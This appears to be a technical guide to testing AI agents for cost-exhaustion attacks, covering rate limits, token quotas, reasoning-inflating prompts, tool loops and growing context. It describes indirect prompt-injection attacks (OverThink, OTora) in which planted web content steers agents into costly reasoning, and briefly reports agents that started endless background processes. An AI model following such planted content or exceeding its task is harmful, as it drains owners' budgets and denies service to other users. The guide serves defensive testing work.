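- **A second key on the same account.** If the API accepts the requests, the limit applies to each key, as the owner of the research assistant expects. A customer who can create ten keys can then send 600 requests a minute.
- **A second network address, with the original key.** If the API accepts these, it is counting by address, at least in part, and a caller with many addresses has many allowances.
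- **A second account, from the original address.** If the API refuses these, the two accounts share a limit, perhaps because the API counts by address or has one limit for everyone. Customers in the same office could lock each other out.
- **A second endpoint.** An endpoint is the address of one function of an API. An older version of the research assistant's API might start the same run without checking the same counter. In ASP.NET Core, a single attribute turns rate limiting off for one endpoint regardless of the limits set elsewhere, according to Kahbazi and colleagues.

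Changing two things at once makes the result ambiguous. Pausing between the two parts of the test also makes it ambiguous, because the original allowance may have refilled. The tester can check for a refill by sending one more request with the original key and settings, which the API should still refuse if the allowance has not refilled.

Some APIs use information supplied by the caller to determine which counter a request adds to. One of Microsoft's examples uses a request header, a labelled line of information sent with the request, so that developers can divide an allowance among their own customers. An example by Kahbazi and colleagues groups callers by the text their software sends to identify itself. Callers can start a new count by changing either value, so the tester should vary such values as well.

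Authentication can also affect the test result. According to Kong's *Rate Limiting Advanced Policy*, the company's gateway for AI services identifies callers by network address if the model or agent has no authentication, and by consumer identity otherwise. A test without a login may therefore use a different counter from the one used for paying customers.

### Reading the responses

The clearest refusal is HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests". Under RFC 6585, the response may include a Retry-After header that gives the time to wait. If it does, the tester can check the header by sending one request shortly before the wait ends and another shortly after.

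A limiter may use another status code. Code Maze notes that ASP.NET Core returns 503, "Service Unavailable", unless the developer changes it. A tester who mistakes this for a crash will report an outage when the limit has worked. Sending an ordinary request from a second account at the same time helps to distinguish a crash from a working limit, provided earlier probes have shown that the accounts do not share a limit.

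Many APIs also report the remaining allowance in headers, but the names and units differ between services. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026) proposes two standard fields to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. RateLimit-Policy gives the limit, such as 60 requests in 60 seconds. RateLimit gives the remaining allowance, such as 12 requests for the next 20 seconds.

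These fields are still a proposal. Version 11 of the draft, dated 23 May 2026, was set to expire on 24 November 2026. Pardue's review of the previous version, *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, found the technical design sound but marked the document "Not Ready", mainly because of many smaller problems. An API is not at fault if it lacks the fields or uses older names.

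The headers also cannot replace counting. The draft allows a server to refuse a request while reporting a remaining allowance, or to accept one after reporting that nothing is left. A proxy between the tester and the API may also resend requests without the tester's knowledge, which uses up the allowance faster than the test log shows. The tester should compare the number of requests sent with the number the server received and the number of runs it started.

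Three other responses are easy to overlook:

1. The API may slow down without refusing anything. The tester can detect this by comparing response times at a low rate and a high rate. Slower answers do reduce the number of requests from a caller who waits for each one, but they may not restrain a caller who sends many in parallel. They may also mean only that the server is struggling.
2. The API may queue the excess. One of the settings that Kahbazi and colleagues describe allows four requests in each 12-second window and holds two more in a queue. If seven arrive together at the start of a window, the service accepts four, holds two until the next window and refuses one. A testing tool that gives up after five seconds would record three failures, although two of those requests might still start paid work later.
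3. The API may return status 200, which means success, with an error in the text. This can happen when an agent streams its answer. OpenAI notes that an error after streaming has begun can arrive as an event within the stream, and by then the API has already sent its status code. A tool that counts only status codes would record a success and report that the limit did not work.

### Two ways to misread a 429

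In the first case, the tester never sees the refusal. OpenAI's official client libraries automatically retry eligible 429 and 503 responses, and other libraries may do the same. A testing tool that uses such a library can send 70 requests, receive ten refusals, retry those ten after a delay, and report 70 successes. The tester would then wrongly report that the rate limit is missing.

Retries can completely hide a limit. In experiments by Farkiani and colleagues, clients used exponential backoff, waiting longer after each failure, and kept trying until the service accepted every request. A log of final outcomes would show no refusals, even when the clients had 800 requests to send to a service that admitted 500 in five minutes. The tester should turn retries off or record every attempt separately.

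Retries can also distort the load. OpenAI warns that retries can multiply when both the application and the library retry requests. If each makes up to three attempts, one intended request can become nine.

The second misreading is to mistake a rate-limit error from the model provider for one from the agent's own API. Some agents pass the provider's error to the user. For example, a typical run of the research assistant sends 25,000 input tokens, and Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2 is 500,000 input tokens a minute, enough for about 20 runs. If the assistant used that model at that limit, with no cached input, a tester sending 60 requests a minute would soon see 429 errors and might conclude that the application has a strict limit when it could have none.

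OpenAI and Anthropic can both return a 429 when traffic grows too quickly, even if the customer is still within the published limits. A flood probe causes this kind of sudden growth. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists further causes, including exhausted credit and a spending limit on the organisation or project. Anthropic also returns a 429 when a customer reaches the monthly spending cap for their usage tier. That response has no Retry-After header, and retrying does not help until access resumes.

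The error code in the response body often identifies what caused a 429. If the agent removes that code, its logs will show whether it called the model before rejecting the request. The simplest check is to repeat the probe with a simulated model that never rejects a request, since any 429s that remain did not come from the provider.

Provider refusals are still worth reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic set limits for a whole organisation, and also for projects or workspaces within it, so every user of the agent may share one allowance. In the example above, one customer could stay within the agent's limit of 60 requests a minute and still send three times what the provider allows for all users combined. The agent's limit works but is too high.

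### Why a request limit does not limit cost

A request limit counts a short question and an expensive research task the same. If each request costs $0.50, a caller who stays at 60 requests a minute spends $1,800 an hour. The same number of the research assistant's typical tasks, at $0.085 each, would cost $306 an hour. The rate limiter works equally well in both cases. Long answers, hidden reasoning and paid tools can all raise the price of a request.

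The owner's $50 daily cap on model spending would stop this, but all customers share it. If nearly all of the $0.50 per request is model fees, one caller could use up the cap with about 100 requests in less than two minutes. Even with a lower limit of six requests a minute, the same caller would use it up in about 17 minutes.

### Limits weighted by tokens or cost

Some gateways address this by counting model tokens instead of requests. Microsoft documents a policy for its Azure gateway that can limit tokens per minute, total tokens over a period from an hour to a year, or both. The policy counts input and output tokens together. The gateway returns 429 when a caller exceeds the rate and 403 (Forbidden) when it exceeds the quota, so a 403 during a test may mean the quota has run out rather than that the login failed.

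The owner chooses what the counter applies to. One of Microsoft's examples allows 5,000 tokens a minute for each network address. That setting would fail badly if the gateway stood between the research assistant and its provider. Every call would come from the assistant's own server, so all customers would share one counter, and a single typical run uses 26,500 tokens. To give each customer a separate limit, the assistant would have to pass the customer's identity to the gateway. A tester can check this by using up one customer's allowance and seeing whether another customer can still get an answer.

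The gateway also cannot measure an answer's length until the model has finished it, so Microsoft warns that simultaneous requests can exceed the limit. Spending caps have the same problem. The policy can estimate input tokens beforehand to refuse some calls earlier. Kong's *AI Rate Limiting Advanced* added a similar estimate in April 2026.

The tester checks whether a limit counts tokens by comparing tasks that use few tokens with tasks that use many. Suppose the research assistant's owner sets a quota of 2.65 million tokens an hour for each customer. That is enough for 100 typical tasks but only 35 runs of the longest task in the baseline. If the gateway accepts the same number of both, it is either miscounting tokens or not enforcing the quota.

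Testers can check the settings to see whether the gateway enforces a token limit or only counts tokens. Google Cloud's *LLMTokenQuota policy* describes counting and enforcement as separate functions, so a token count on a dashboard does not prove that the gateway will refuse requests over the limit.

Even a working token limit allows a range of costs. At the research assistant's prices, 2.65 million tokens cost $5.30 if they are all input and $26.50 if they are all output. The limit also leaves out search fees. Kong's gateway can count cost instead, using token data from the provider. This is closer to what the owner wants to control, but the tester should check the prices in the gateway's settings against a recent invoice, because entering half the real price would allow twice the intended spending.

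Providers' token limits do not track cost exactly either. Anthropic sets separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens, but by default it does not count cached input towards the input limit. In its example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute could process 10 million if 80% of them came from the cache, and would still pay a reduced price for the cached tokens. According to OpenAI's documentation, the maximum answer length set in a request can count towards the limit even if the model writes much less, so an agent that requests a large maximum may hit the limit early while spending little.

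*Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) found that the same content needs 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens in Malay as in English, and up to 7.65 times as many in Tamil. A token limit that seems generous in an English test could stop a Tamil-speaking customer after a few ordinary questions, so the tester should repeat the low-token tasks in the languages customers use.

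## Testing what a single request can cost

A token quota limits how many tokens a customer can use in an hour, but a single request can still use a large share of them. Testers measure that share by sending individual requests that are likely to use many tokens and counting how many each one uses.

### Why a short request can be expensive

A model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then makes another full pass for every token of its answer, as *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains. The server also keeps intermediate results in memory until the answer is finished. A long answer therefore occupies the hardware for much longer than a prompt of the same length, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

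The output includes any hidden reasoning, and reasoning models tend to generate more of it when a task looks harder. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) points out that two identical answers from the same model can therefore differ greatly in price. It gives the output price of GPT-5.5 Pro as $270 per million tokens, so 20,000 reasoning tokens would cost $5.40.

Attachments are another hidden cost. A user may type one sentence and attach a long report, and the model has to process every page. Providers also convert images into tokens, each by its own rules, so a file's size in bytes is a poor guide to what it costs to process.

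The table shows the cost of each of four model calls by the research assistant. It assumes a 100-page file with 600 tokens per page and a model whose hidden reasoning does not count toward the assistant's limit of 4,000 output tokens.

| Request | Input tokens | Visible output | Hidden reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 2,000 | 300 | 0 | $0.007 |
| Request for a very long answer | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 | $0.044 |
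| Question with a 100-page file | 62,000 | 300 | 0 | $0.127 |
| Short puzzle | 2,000 | 300 | 20,000 | $0.207 |

The puzzle costs almost 30 times as much as the ordinary question, and its reply is no longer.

### What an output limit covers

The output limit sent with each model call does not cap input, tool fees or the number of calls. In the table, it caps the cost of the very long answer at $0.044, about half the cost of a typical five-call run. If all five calls reached the limit, the run would cost about $0.34, partly because each long answer also becomes input to later calls.

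It is less clear whether the limit covers hidden reasoning. Khan says it does not. But Kumar and colleagues describe users who exhaust an output limit and may pay for an incomplete or empty answer, which would happen if the limit counted reasoning too. Both could be right, for different providers or models.

The tester can check with one call whether a particular agent's token limit includes reasoning. The tester sets the limit to 500 tokens, sends a task that needs long reasoning, and looks up how many output tokens the provider billed. If the provider billed 500 and the reply is empty or cut short, the limit includes reasoning. If it billed several thousand, reasoning needs a separate limit. The test is worth repeating whenever the owner changes the model.

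Counting reasoning tokens toward the limit controls cost better, but it can also make the agent fail on legitimate hard questions. On the puzzle in the table, the agent would stop at 4,000 tokens and the request would cost $0.044, perhaps without producing an answer. The tester should check that the longest ordinary tasks still finish under the limit.

### Probing with oversized input

This probe checks whether the agent refuses or shortens input above a set size. The tester measures the input tokens in each model call and records a finding if they exceed the owner's maximum.

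The research assistant's table of expected limits has no maximum for input, so the tester would have to agree on one with the owner, say 10,000 tokens for the first call. Reasonable test inputs would then be 9,000, 11,000 and 200,000 tokens. The 11,000-token input tests the agent's own limit. The largest input is not enough by itself because it may exceed the model's context window, the most text the model can process at once, in which case the provider would refuse it even if the agent had no limit.

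Sauter describes floods that mix ordinary text, code and special characters. This variety matters if the agent measures input in characters, because some text produces far more tokens than other text of the same length. The tester should also try every way text can reach the model, because a limit on the message box may not apply to an uploaded file or a downloaded web page.

Agents often shorten long content before using it. *OTora* lists truncating, summarising and extracting relevant parts as common methods. Truncation costs nothing, but a model that writes a summary first has to process the full text, which costs $0.40 for 200,000 tokens at the assistant's prices. The call that answers the question will look small, so the tester also has to check the calls before it.

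### Probing for very long output

The tester measures billed output tokens per call and compares them with the research assistant's baseline of about 300 for ordinary requests and with the limit of 4,000. An output above 4,000 means the limit has failed. If many outputs stop at exactly 4,000, the limit works, and the owner has to decide whether that much output is affordable.

Giskard's documentation does not define how long a response must be to fail its long-output probe. Sauter's test for promptfoo sets a 1,000-character threshold but checks only the returned text. An agent that generated a long answer and then trimmed it for display would pass, despite the cost of generating the full answer.

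*BenchOverflow* (2026) offers a better way to measure this. It sent nine models plain-text prompts designed to produce long answers, stopped every answer at 5,000 tokens, and compared the distribution of lengths with that for ordinary requests from a public dataset. All nine models wrote longer answers to the test prompts. It also tracked how often answers passed 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The higher threshold separated prompts that pushed answers towards the 5,000-token limit from those that only made them somewhat longer. An average can hide this difference, because a few very long answers among many short ones may raise it by the same amount as a small increase in every answer.

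A tester who tries only one kind of prompt could easily report that a vulnerable model is safe, because the same attack can produce long output from one model and short output from another. In *Crabs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested several simple attacks before introducing their own. A counting task produced an average of 112 tokens from GPT-4o mini and 6,578 from a small Qwen model. Repetition produced an average of 3,395 tokens from GPT-4o mini but only 380 from a Ministral model.

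The AutoDoS method expands a broad question into many detailed sub-questions and uses other models to refine the request. In tests on 11 models, answers usually reached the maximum length allowed, which was 8,192 or 16,384 tokens depending on the model. They were more than seven times as long as answers to normal requests.

The study's best-known figure, a 250-fold increase in latency, comes from one model on a server that the researchers loaded to simulate many users. Another model slowed about 20-fold on the same kind of test. Across models, response time rose by a little over five times on average, which is closer to what a tester sending single requests should expect. In the server test, just eight simultaneous attack requests caused a crash, whereas 64 ordinary ones had used only 45% of the server's memory.

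ThinkTrap, by Li and colleagues, uses much shorter prompts. It searches for 20-token prompts that produce very long answers, using only the length of each answer as a guide and without access to the model's internals. The researchers tried it on eight models and counted an attack as successful when the output reached about 4,000 tokens. The search cost roughly $0.02 for DeepSeek R1 and $0.44 for the most expensive example they priced.

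These prompts did not transfer well from the model they were made for to unrelated models, where most answers stayed below 800 tokens. They transferred better to models that had received the same later training. A scanner with a fixed list of prompts may therefore miss a weakness that a tailored search would find, so passing such a scan is weak evidence that a model resists this kind of prompt.

ThinkTrap also shows that a sensible output limit may be too high for the hardware when owners run the model on their own server. The researchers sent ten prompts a minute to a model on four consumer graphics cards. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the server slowed almost as badly as with no practical limit. It still slowed at 256 tokens and remained stable only at 128.

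At ten requests a minute and 1,024 tokens per request, the server has to generate about 171 tokens a second. At 256 tokens per request it has to generate about 43 a second, and at 128, about 21. The server could apparently keep up with 21 tokens a second but not 43. Before sending any requests, a tester can multiply the permitted request rate by the output limit and compare the result with the speed the server can sustain.

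### Probing for long reasoning

In this probe, the tester sends tasks that require many reasoning steps and measures how many reasoning tokens the system uses. Promptfoo's version uses logic puzzles, nested decisions and multi-stage optimisation problems. It assesses whether the system limits computation, recognises these tasks as traps and answers directly. The documentation gives no token count or response time as a threshold for failure, so testers who use it should add one.

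Giskard's documentation describes a clearer comparison, in which a probe sends standard questions and obfuscated versions that require a reasoning step, then compares latency and token counts. A significant increase on the obfuscated versions indicates a vulnerability. Pairing the questions is a good design because the underlying question stays the same. But some increase is expected because decoding the question takes extra work, and Giskard doesn't say how much is significant.

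A ratio alone is a poor way to decide whether a request fails the test. The research assistant's output could grow eightfold, from 300 tokens to 2,400, and add only about two cents to the cost. A better rule would require both a large increase over the paired question and a total above an amount agreed with the owner. If the owner has set a hard limit on reasoning, any call that exceeds it is a finding, regardless of the ratio.

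How hard a task is for people does not predict how many tokens a model will use on it. Kumar and colleagues gave several kinds of problem to three reasoning models. The models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,464 on quantum problems. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that models generate the most tokens when a task has many small steps that they can check and redo. This gives testers a reason not to rely on problems that merely look hard.

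Such tasks also take little computing power to produce. *SMTrap* (2026) used ordinary processors to generate constraint puzzles that cause a reasoning model to search at length. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that another method, ReasoningBomb, produced an average of 18,759 output tokens, six to seven times as many as normal queries. The size in the fourth row of the table above is therefore realistic for a successful probe.

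### When the expensive task comes from a web page

A resource-intensive task can come from retrieved content instead of the user. In Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack, the user asks an ordinary question, and the application retrieves a page where an attacker has planted an unrelated problem. The model works through this problem, then answers the user without mentioning it.

The researchers tested this on nine models, using up to 150 questions from each of three datasets. The largest increases in reasoning were 46-fold on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, 13-fold on FreshQA and 12-fold on MuSR. These figures depend partly on how little reasoning the original question needed. In one FreshQA example, reasoning rose from 384 to 10,624 tokens. Altered images had a much smaller effect, at most 2.7-fold. The researchers also planted problems in files that coding agents read. The paper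 gives two different maximums for the resulting increase, 12.7-fold and 17-fold.

OTora extends the idea to agents that take several steps. First it plants a short piece of text that leads the agent to visit a page the attacker controls. That page contains a demanding task and instructions that stay in the agent's history, so later steps also involve more reasoning. The researchers tested shopping, email and operating-system agents on 50 tasks per setting. These are the results for the shopping agent:

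| Model | Increase in reasoning tokens | Time without and with the attack | Accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.1-fold | 18 s, 170 s | 92%, 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.7-fold | 30 s, 325 s | 95%, 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1-fold | 28 s, 310 s | 96%, 96.3% |

The largest increase among the three agents was 10.8-fold. Accuracy hardly changed, although 50 tasks are too few to rule out a drop of a few percentage points. The token counts cover only reasoning visible in the agent's output.

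The attack also does not always succeed. On the two larger models, whose internals the researchers could fully access, the complete attack worked in an estimated 76% to 87% of cases. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through its API, the estimate was 30% to 48%. A tester who plants one page, sees no effect and stops could miss the weakness. The test should record separately whether the agent visited the page and whether its reasoning then increased, because a failed visit does not test the reasoning limit.

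### Reading the usage records

The OTora and OverThink results show that a run can be expensive even when its final answer is correct. Evidence of what a run cost is in the usage record, which the provider returns with each call or shows on the account.

For each call, the tester should save the counts of input tokens, cached input tokens, visible output tokens and reasoning tokens, where the provider reports them. Cached input should be recorded separately because providers charge less for it. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) calculates session costs by applying separate listed prices to uncached input, cached input and output. The total should include calls that failed or hit a limit, since the provider may have charged for those too.

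The tester then has to choose what to compare the total with and state it in the report, because a factor is almost impossible to interpret without its reference amount. *Persistent Billable State* calculates its amplification factor by dividing the input tokens of all calls in a session by those of the first call. The research assistant's typical task already has a factor of 12.5 by this measure, because its five calls send 25,000 input tokens and the first sends 2,000. OTora's tenfold increase, by contrast, is relative to the same agent without an attack.

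Tests should also measure total resource use across the whole run. OTora tested a monitor that stopped the agent if any single turn used far more reasoning than normal. At one setting, the monitor cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 58%, but it also stopped 28% of ordinary tasks. Attacks that got through still increased reasoning about ninefold because they spread it over many turns. A test that looks only for one unusually large call would miss these attacks too.

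### What response time can reveal

A black-box tester has no usage records and must rely on response time. Because models generate tokens one after another, a long delay before a short answer could mean a lot of hidden reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, for example, 20,000 reasoning tokens would take nearly seven minutes.

A busy provider or a slow tool can cause the same delay. In Li and colleagues' tests, other traffic strongly affected response time. As unfinished requests built up on their server, new ones waited longer for a first token and then received the rest more slowly. A tester who sends many probes at once can cause a slowdown and then report it as a finding.

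Even in a controlled experiment, time is a poor measure of token use. In the OTora table, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 9.4 times as long under attack but used only 5.1 times as many reasoning tokens. With a different planted task, the same agent finished sooner, in 160 seconds instead of 170, but used more reasoning tokens, 5.4 times as many as without an attack.

Black-box testers can reduce timing noise by alternating probes with matched ordinary questions, one at a time, over several hours. If the probes are consistently slower, testers can report that they delay the agent. They cannot calculate the probes' cost from that delay, so they should ask the owner for the usage records from the same period.

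### Who pays and who loses service

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter to anyone other than the person paying for the tokens. Luo and colleagues argue that expensive model calls are unlikely to make an agent much less available to other users, because agents usually rely on models from large providers, such as OpenAI, that manage and isolate resources well.

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) argues the opposite, that attackers with multiple accounts can exhaust a provider's computing resources and degrade its service. *ThinkTrap* does not settle the matter, because it sent only a limited number of ordinary-looking queries to commercial services and ran the damaging tests on servers the researchers had permission to overload. Luo and colleagues' argument is plausible for separate customers of a large provider, but they present the isolation as background and do not test it.

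The argument does not apply to an owner who runs the model on their own hardware, where no provider protects other users from an expensive request. Li and colleagues found that scheduling can help. They had the server pause each request after a fixed number of tokens and move it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running when there was one attacker, but it delayed legitimate long answers, and several attackers at once could still fill the queue.

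Isolating a provider's customers from each other also doesn't protect one agent's users from each other, because those users share the account's allowance. If the research assistant's account allows 500,000 input tokens a minute, eight questions with a 100-page file use 496,000 of them.

The cost falls on whoever pays by the token, which for the research assistant is its owner. Kumar and colleagues note that people who use a chatbot for free or for a flat fee do not pay for extra reasoning, so the company that runs the service does. *SMTrap* makes the same point about providers that sell access through quotas or at a fixed rate.

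To measure the effect on other users, the tester can send resource-intensive probes from one account while sending ordinary questions from a second, and compare the second account's response times and errors with its baseline. A higher bill is a financial finding, and if the second account slows down or receives errors, the finding is also about availability.

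## Testing loops, tool calls and growing context

An agent can keep every model call within its limits and still run up a large bill by making too many calls. The bill grows faster than the number of calls because the agent's software normally resends earlier tool results to the model at each step. To check for this, a tester provides the agent with tools whose results always give it a reason to make another call, then records when the run stops and what stopped it.

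### Why cost grows faster than the number of steps

Suppose the first model call contains *P* input tokens and each tool result adds *T* tokens to the history. The first call sends *P* tokens, the second sends *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and so on. The total input for *N* calls is:

*N* × *P* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with its square. If *P* is 2,000 and *T* is 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens and fifty use 1,325,000. Five times as many calls use about 20 times as many tokens. *Persistent Billable State* gives the same formula and notes that this growth is normal for any agent that keeps a record of its earlier work, so the growth alone is not a sign of an attack.

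The research assistant's history grows by 1,500 tokens a step, so *T* is 1,500. The table leaves out search fees.

| Steps in one run | Total input tokens | Model cost | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | $0.065 | $0.013 |
| 20 | 325,000 | $0.71 | $0.036 |
| 100 | 7,625,000 | $15.55 | $0.16 |
| 181 | 24,797,000 | $50.14 | $0.28 |

In the last row, one looping run passes the owner's $50 daily cap on model spending and cuts off every other customer. At the baseline's eight seconds a step, that takes about 24 minutes, and the rate limiter would have counted only one request.

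The formula applies only while the software keeps the whole history and the history fits in the model's context window. Once the window is full, either the provider refuses the call or the software shortens the history (compaction). With compaction, no call can cost more than one that fills the window, so the total grows in proportion to the number of calls. A loop can still be expensive, since each call near a 200,000-token window costs about $0.40 at the assistant's prices. Testers should note when compaction happens, because they could mistake the sudden drop in input for the end of a loop.

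Prompt caching reduces the cost of this growth but does not eliminate it. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its processing of that text and charges less for those tokens. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and the provider caches all the text it has already processed. The ten calls above would then cost as much as 16,400 full-price tokens, and the fifty calls as much as 178,400. Five times as many calls would cost about 11 times as much, instead of 20.

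Savings from caching vary widely between providers. In one set of 20 sessions in *Persistent Billable State*, Mistral served 57.9% of the input from its cache, which halved the cost. In a matching set, Groq served 2.0% from its cache, which reduced the cost by 0.9%. The tester should therefore take the cached share from the usage records instead of assuming a discount. If a provider's rate limit excludes cached input, as Anthropic's does by default, a loop that mostly resends cached history may also use little of that limit.

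### Probes for loops

These probes use simulated tools, so a loop incurs model fees but no search fees. The tester caps the test well above the owner's limit, such as at 100 steps for an agent that should stop at 20. The tester also saves a trace, an ordered record of model calls, tool calls, results and token counts.

| What the simulated tool does | Limit that should stop the run | Trace if no limit does |
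|---|---|---|
| Always offers another page | Step cap, or a maximum number of pages | Calls to one tool with a rising page number; input grows by a steady amount |
| Fails every time | Retry cap, with a step cap behind it | The same call and error repeated; input grows slowly because errors are short |
| Refers the agent to a second tool, which refers it back | Cap on all tool calls in the run | Two tools alternate |
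| Returns several new topics for each search | Cap on all tool calls, and a depth limit | Searches multiply and move further from the question |
| Returns short results that gradually get longer | Token or spending limit for the run, and a cap on result size | Early steps look normal, then each step adds more input than the last |

**Endless pages.** A check for identical calls will miss a loop through endless pages because the page number changes each time. The results can also look ordinary. In an example from *Persistent Billable State*, an agent looking for a report received 200 partial matches and a pointer to page 2. The tester should also run a version that ends after ten pages, to check that the limit still lets the agent finish a legitimate long list.

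It helps to test a failing tool with both a temporary error, such as a busy server, and a permanent one, such as a missing file, because retrying makes sense only for the temporary error. The tester should count attempts in the tool's own log, because a software library may retry several times within what the agent records as one step.

Tools that each work as designed can still fail in combination. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a database tool whose instructions told the agent to refresh the session immediately after connecting. The refresh invalidated the connection, so the agent's code always failed, and the agent kept rewriting it without running the user's query. Testing each tool separately would not reveal this fault.

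Some agents limit consecutive calls to one tool, but the count restarts whenever the agent switches tools, so the limit never stops a loop between two tools that refer to each other. Two agents can also keep each other running. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system could fall into costly conversational loops. If each message starts a new run, a per-run step cap resets every time, so the limit has to cover the whole conversation.

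The agents in that study also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. The tester should therefore check what is still running after the agent has answered.

Security specialists use the term "fan-out" for what happens when a source keeps returning more topics for an agent to look up. MITRE lists it among the ways an attacker can waste an agent's resources. In Forcepoint's simulation of fan-out, the unprotected agent made 500 tool calls and the protected agent made one. Jyotika Singh, a Forcepoint researcher, told SC Media that the cost rises nonlinearly because each call can return several more items to look up.

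A depth limit alone is weak protection, because the number of searches also depends on how many topics the agent follows from each one. If every search returns five new topics and the agent follows them all, it makes 156 searches by the third level below the original question and 781 by the fourth. With 20 topics per search, it makes 8,421 by the third level.

A step cap may not help much either if it counts only model calls, because many agents can request several searches in one step. If the research assistant ran twenty steps with ten searches each, the search fees would cost $2. The tester should find out which kind of call the cap counts. If the agent has several controls, the tester should repeat the probe with only one control enabled at a time to see which work.

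A probe whose tool results start small and grow checks whether the agent has a limit besides its step cap. If the first result adds 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the third 3,000, and so on, a 20-step run with a 2,000-token prompt uses 1,370,000 input tokens. The same run uses 230,000 if every result adds 1,000 tokens. A step cap of 20 allows both. After five steps the totals are only 30,000 and 20,000, so a tester who stops there, or a monitor that checks only the start of a run, could easily miss the difference.

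#### Separating the limit from the model's judgement

A probe that ends early may not have reached a limit. The model may have noticed that it was making no progress and given an answer. That is good behaviour, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model kept going, and a different model might not stop.

To test the step cap itself, the tester can replace the model with a short script that always requests another tool call. If the agent stops the script at step 20, the cap works, but if the script reaches the test's ceiling of 100 steps, the cap is missing or broken. The tester can then run the probe with the real model to see how easily it gets stuck in the loop.

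The runs with the real model should include all the tools the agent normally has. Many agents now connect to other companies' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling tools. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* warns that even without an attacker, tools that are reasonable individually can lead to longer sequences of actions and higher token costs when an agent has them together.

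Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, found a related effect when they compared agents given 14 deliberately looping tools with agents given the same 14 plus 100 ordinary tools. In most combinations of model and dataset, the mixed set increased token use by at least as much as the looping tools alone. For one model answering science questions, token use rose 6.1-fold with the looping tools alone and 10.8-fold with the mixed set. The researchers suggest that ordinary calls between the looping ones make the repetition harder for the model to recognise, but they did not test this.

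### Testing a long session

Costs can also build up across many short runs that share a conversation history. In an example from the 2026 edition of the OWASP list, quoted by SC Media, the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100. Each request stays within its budget and triggers no rate limit, but many such sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars.

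If the cost rises linearly, one session of 100 turns costs about $25. A limit of $1 per request would never take effect, and neither would the research assistant's rate limit if the user sent one message a minute. A step cap would not help because every run is short. The limit has to apply to total spending across the session or, better, across all of a customer's sessions, since a customer can have several open.

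For this probe, the tester repeats the same ordinary question in one session and records the cost each time. Suppose the research assistant keeps everything in its history and takes five steps per question. Each finished run adds about 6,300 tokens, so the tenth question starts with about 58,700 tokens instead of 2,000. It costs about $0.65, compared with $0.085 for the first. The tester then asks the question again in a new session. If the cost falls back to $0.085, the accumulated history caused the increase.

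An agent could handle a growing context safely by shortening the history, refusing further requests past a set limit, or asking the user to start a new session. The owner needs to choose one before testing so that the tester knows what to look for.

### What DoW-BENCH found

The most detailed measurements of growing context come from DoW-BENCH (DoW stands for "denial of wallet"), the test system built for *Persistent Billable State*. The attacker controls only the results of one tool that the agent already has permission to use. Those results contain filler and a plausible reason to make another call.

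Each test began with a new session and a request of two to ten tokens. DoW-BENCH recorded input tokens, output tokens, tool calls and how the session ended. The main dataset has 243 sessions on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Nemotron 120B and Qwen 3 235B.

The researchers calculated costs for 78 sessions on services with a listed price, 69 of them attacks and nine ordinary use. A few of these sessions came from outside the main dataset. The table includes the share of sessions that cost more than $0.10, the middle setting of the researchers' circuit breaker.

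| Type of attack | What the tool's results do | Median cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Add filler of a similar size each time | $1.29 | $3.40 | 14 of 16 |
| Polymorphic | Change format and length between calls | $1.07 | $2.99 | 12 of 14 |
| Cross-tool | Send the agent from one tool to another | $0.36 | $1.07 | 2 of 3 |
| Stealth | Start small, then grow | $0.58 | $0.72 | 17 of 19 |
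| Output-heavy | Ask the model to write long answers | $0.06 | $0.81 | 1 of 3 |
| Adaptive | Grow only while the agent keeps calling | $0.08 | $1.37 | 5 of 14 |
| None (ordinary use) | Return normal results | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 of 9 |

Of the 69 attacks, 51 cost more than $0.10, and every type had at least one session above the $0.025 maximum for ordinary sessions. The difference is large enough to be convincing even with only nine ordinary sessions. But two of the attack types have only three priced sessions each, so the table does not give a reliable ranking. The dollar amounts are list prices multiplied by token counts, and several of the models date from 2024, so the amounts for a current agent will probably differ.

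Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, growth in input correlated strongly with the number of turns (0.79) and the number of tool calls (0.81). All nine direct attacks on Llama 3.3 70B ended within two turns. The stealth and adaptive attacks kept that model running longer and made its input grow far more, so a tester who tried only direct attacks might have concluded that the model was safe.

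A smaller comparison supports this explanation. On two other models, the researchers compared three of the attacks with ordinary sessions in which the agent also took four turns and made four tool calls. The attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as ordinary use, so one was cheaper. This suggests that much of the cost in the main experiment came from the extra turns, and that a low step cap would have prevented it.

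### Keeping, dropping or compressing the history

If resending old results is expensive, an obvious remedy is to stop sending them. *Persistent Billable State* tested this with three ways of handling history:

- **Keep** sends every earlier tool result in full.
- **Drop** sends the latest result in full and replaces each earlier one with a short note of where it came from.
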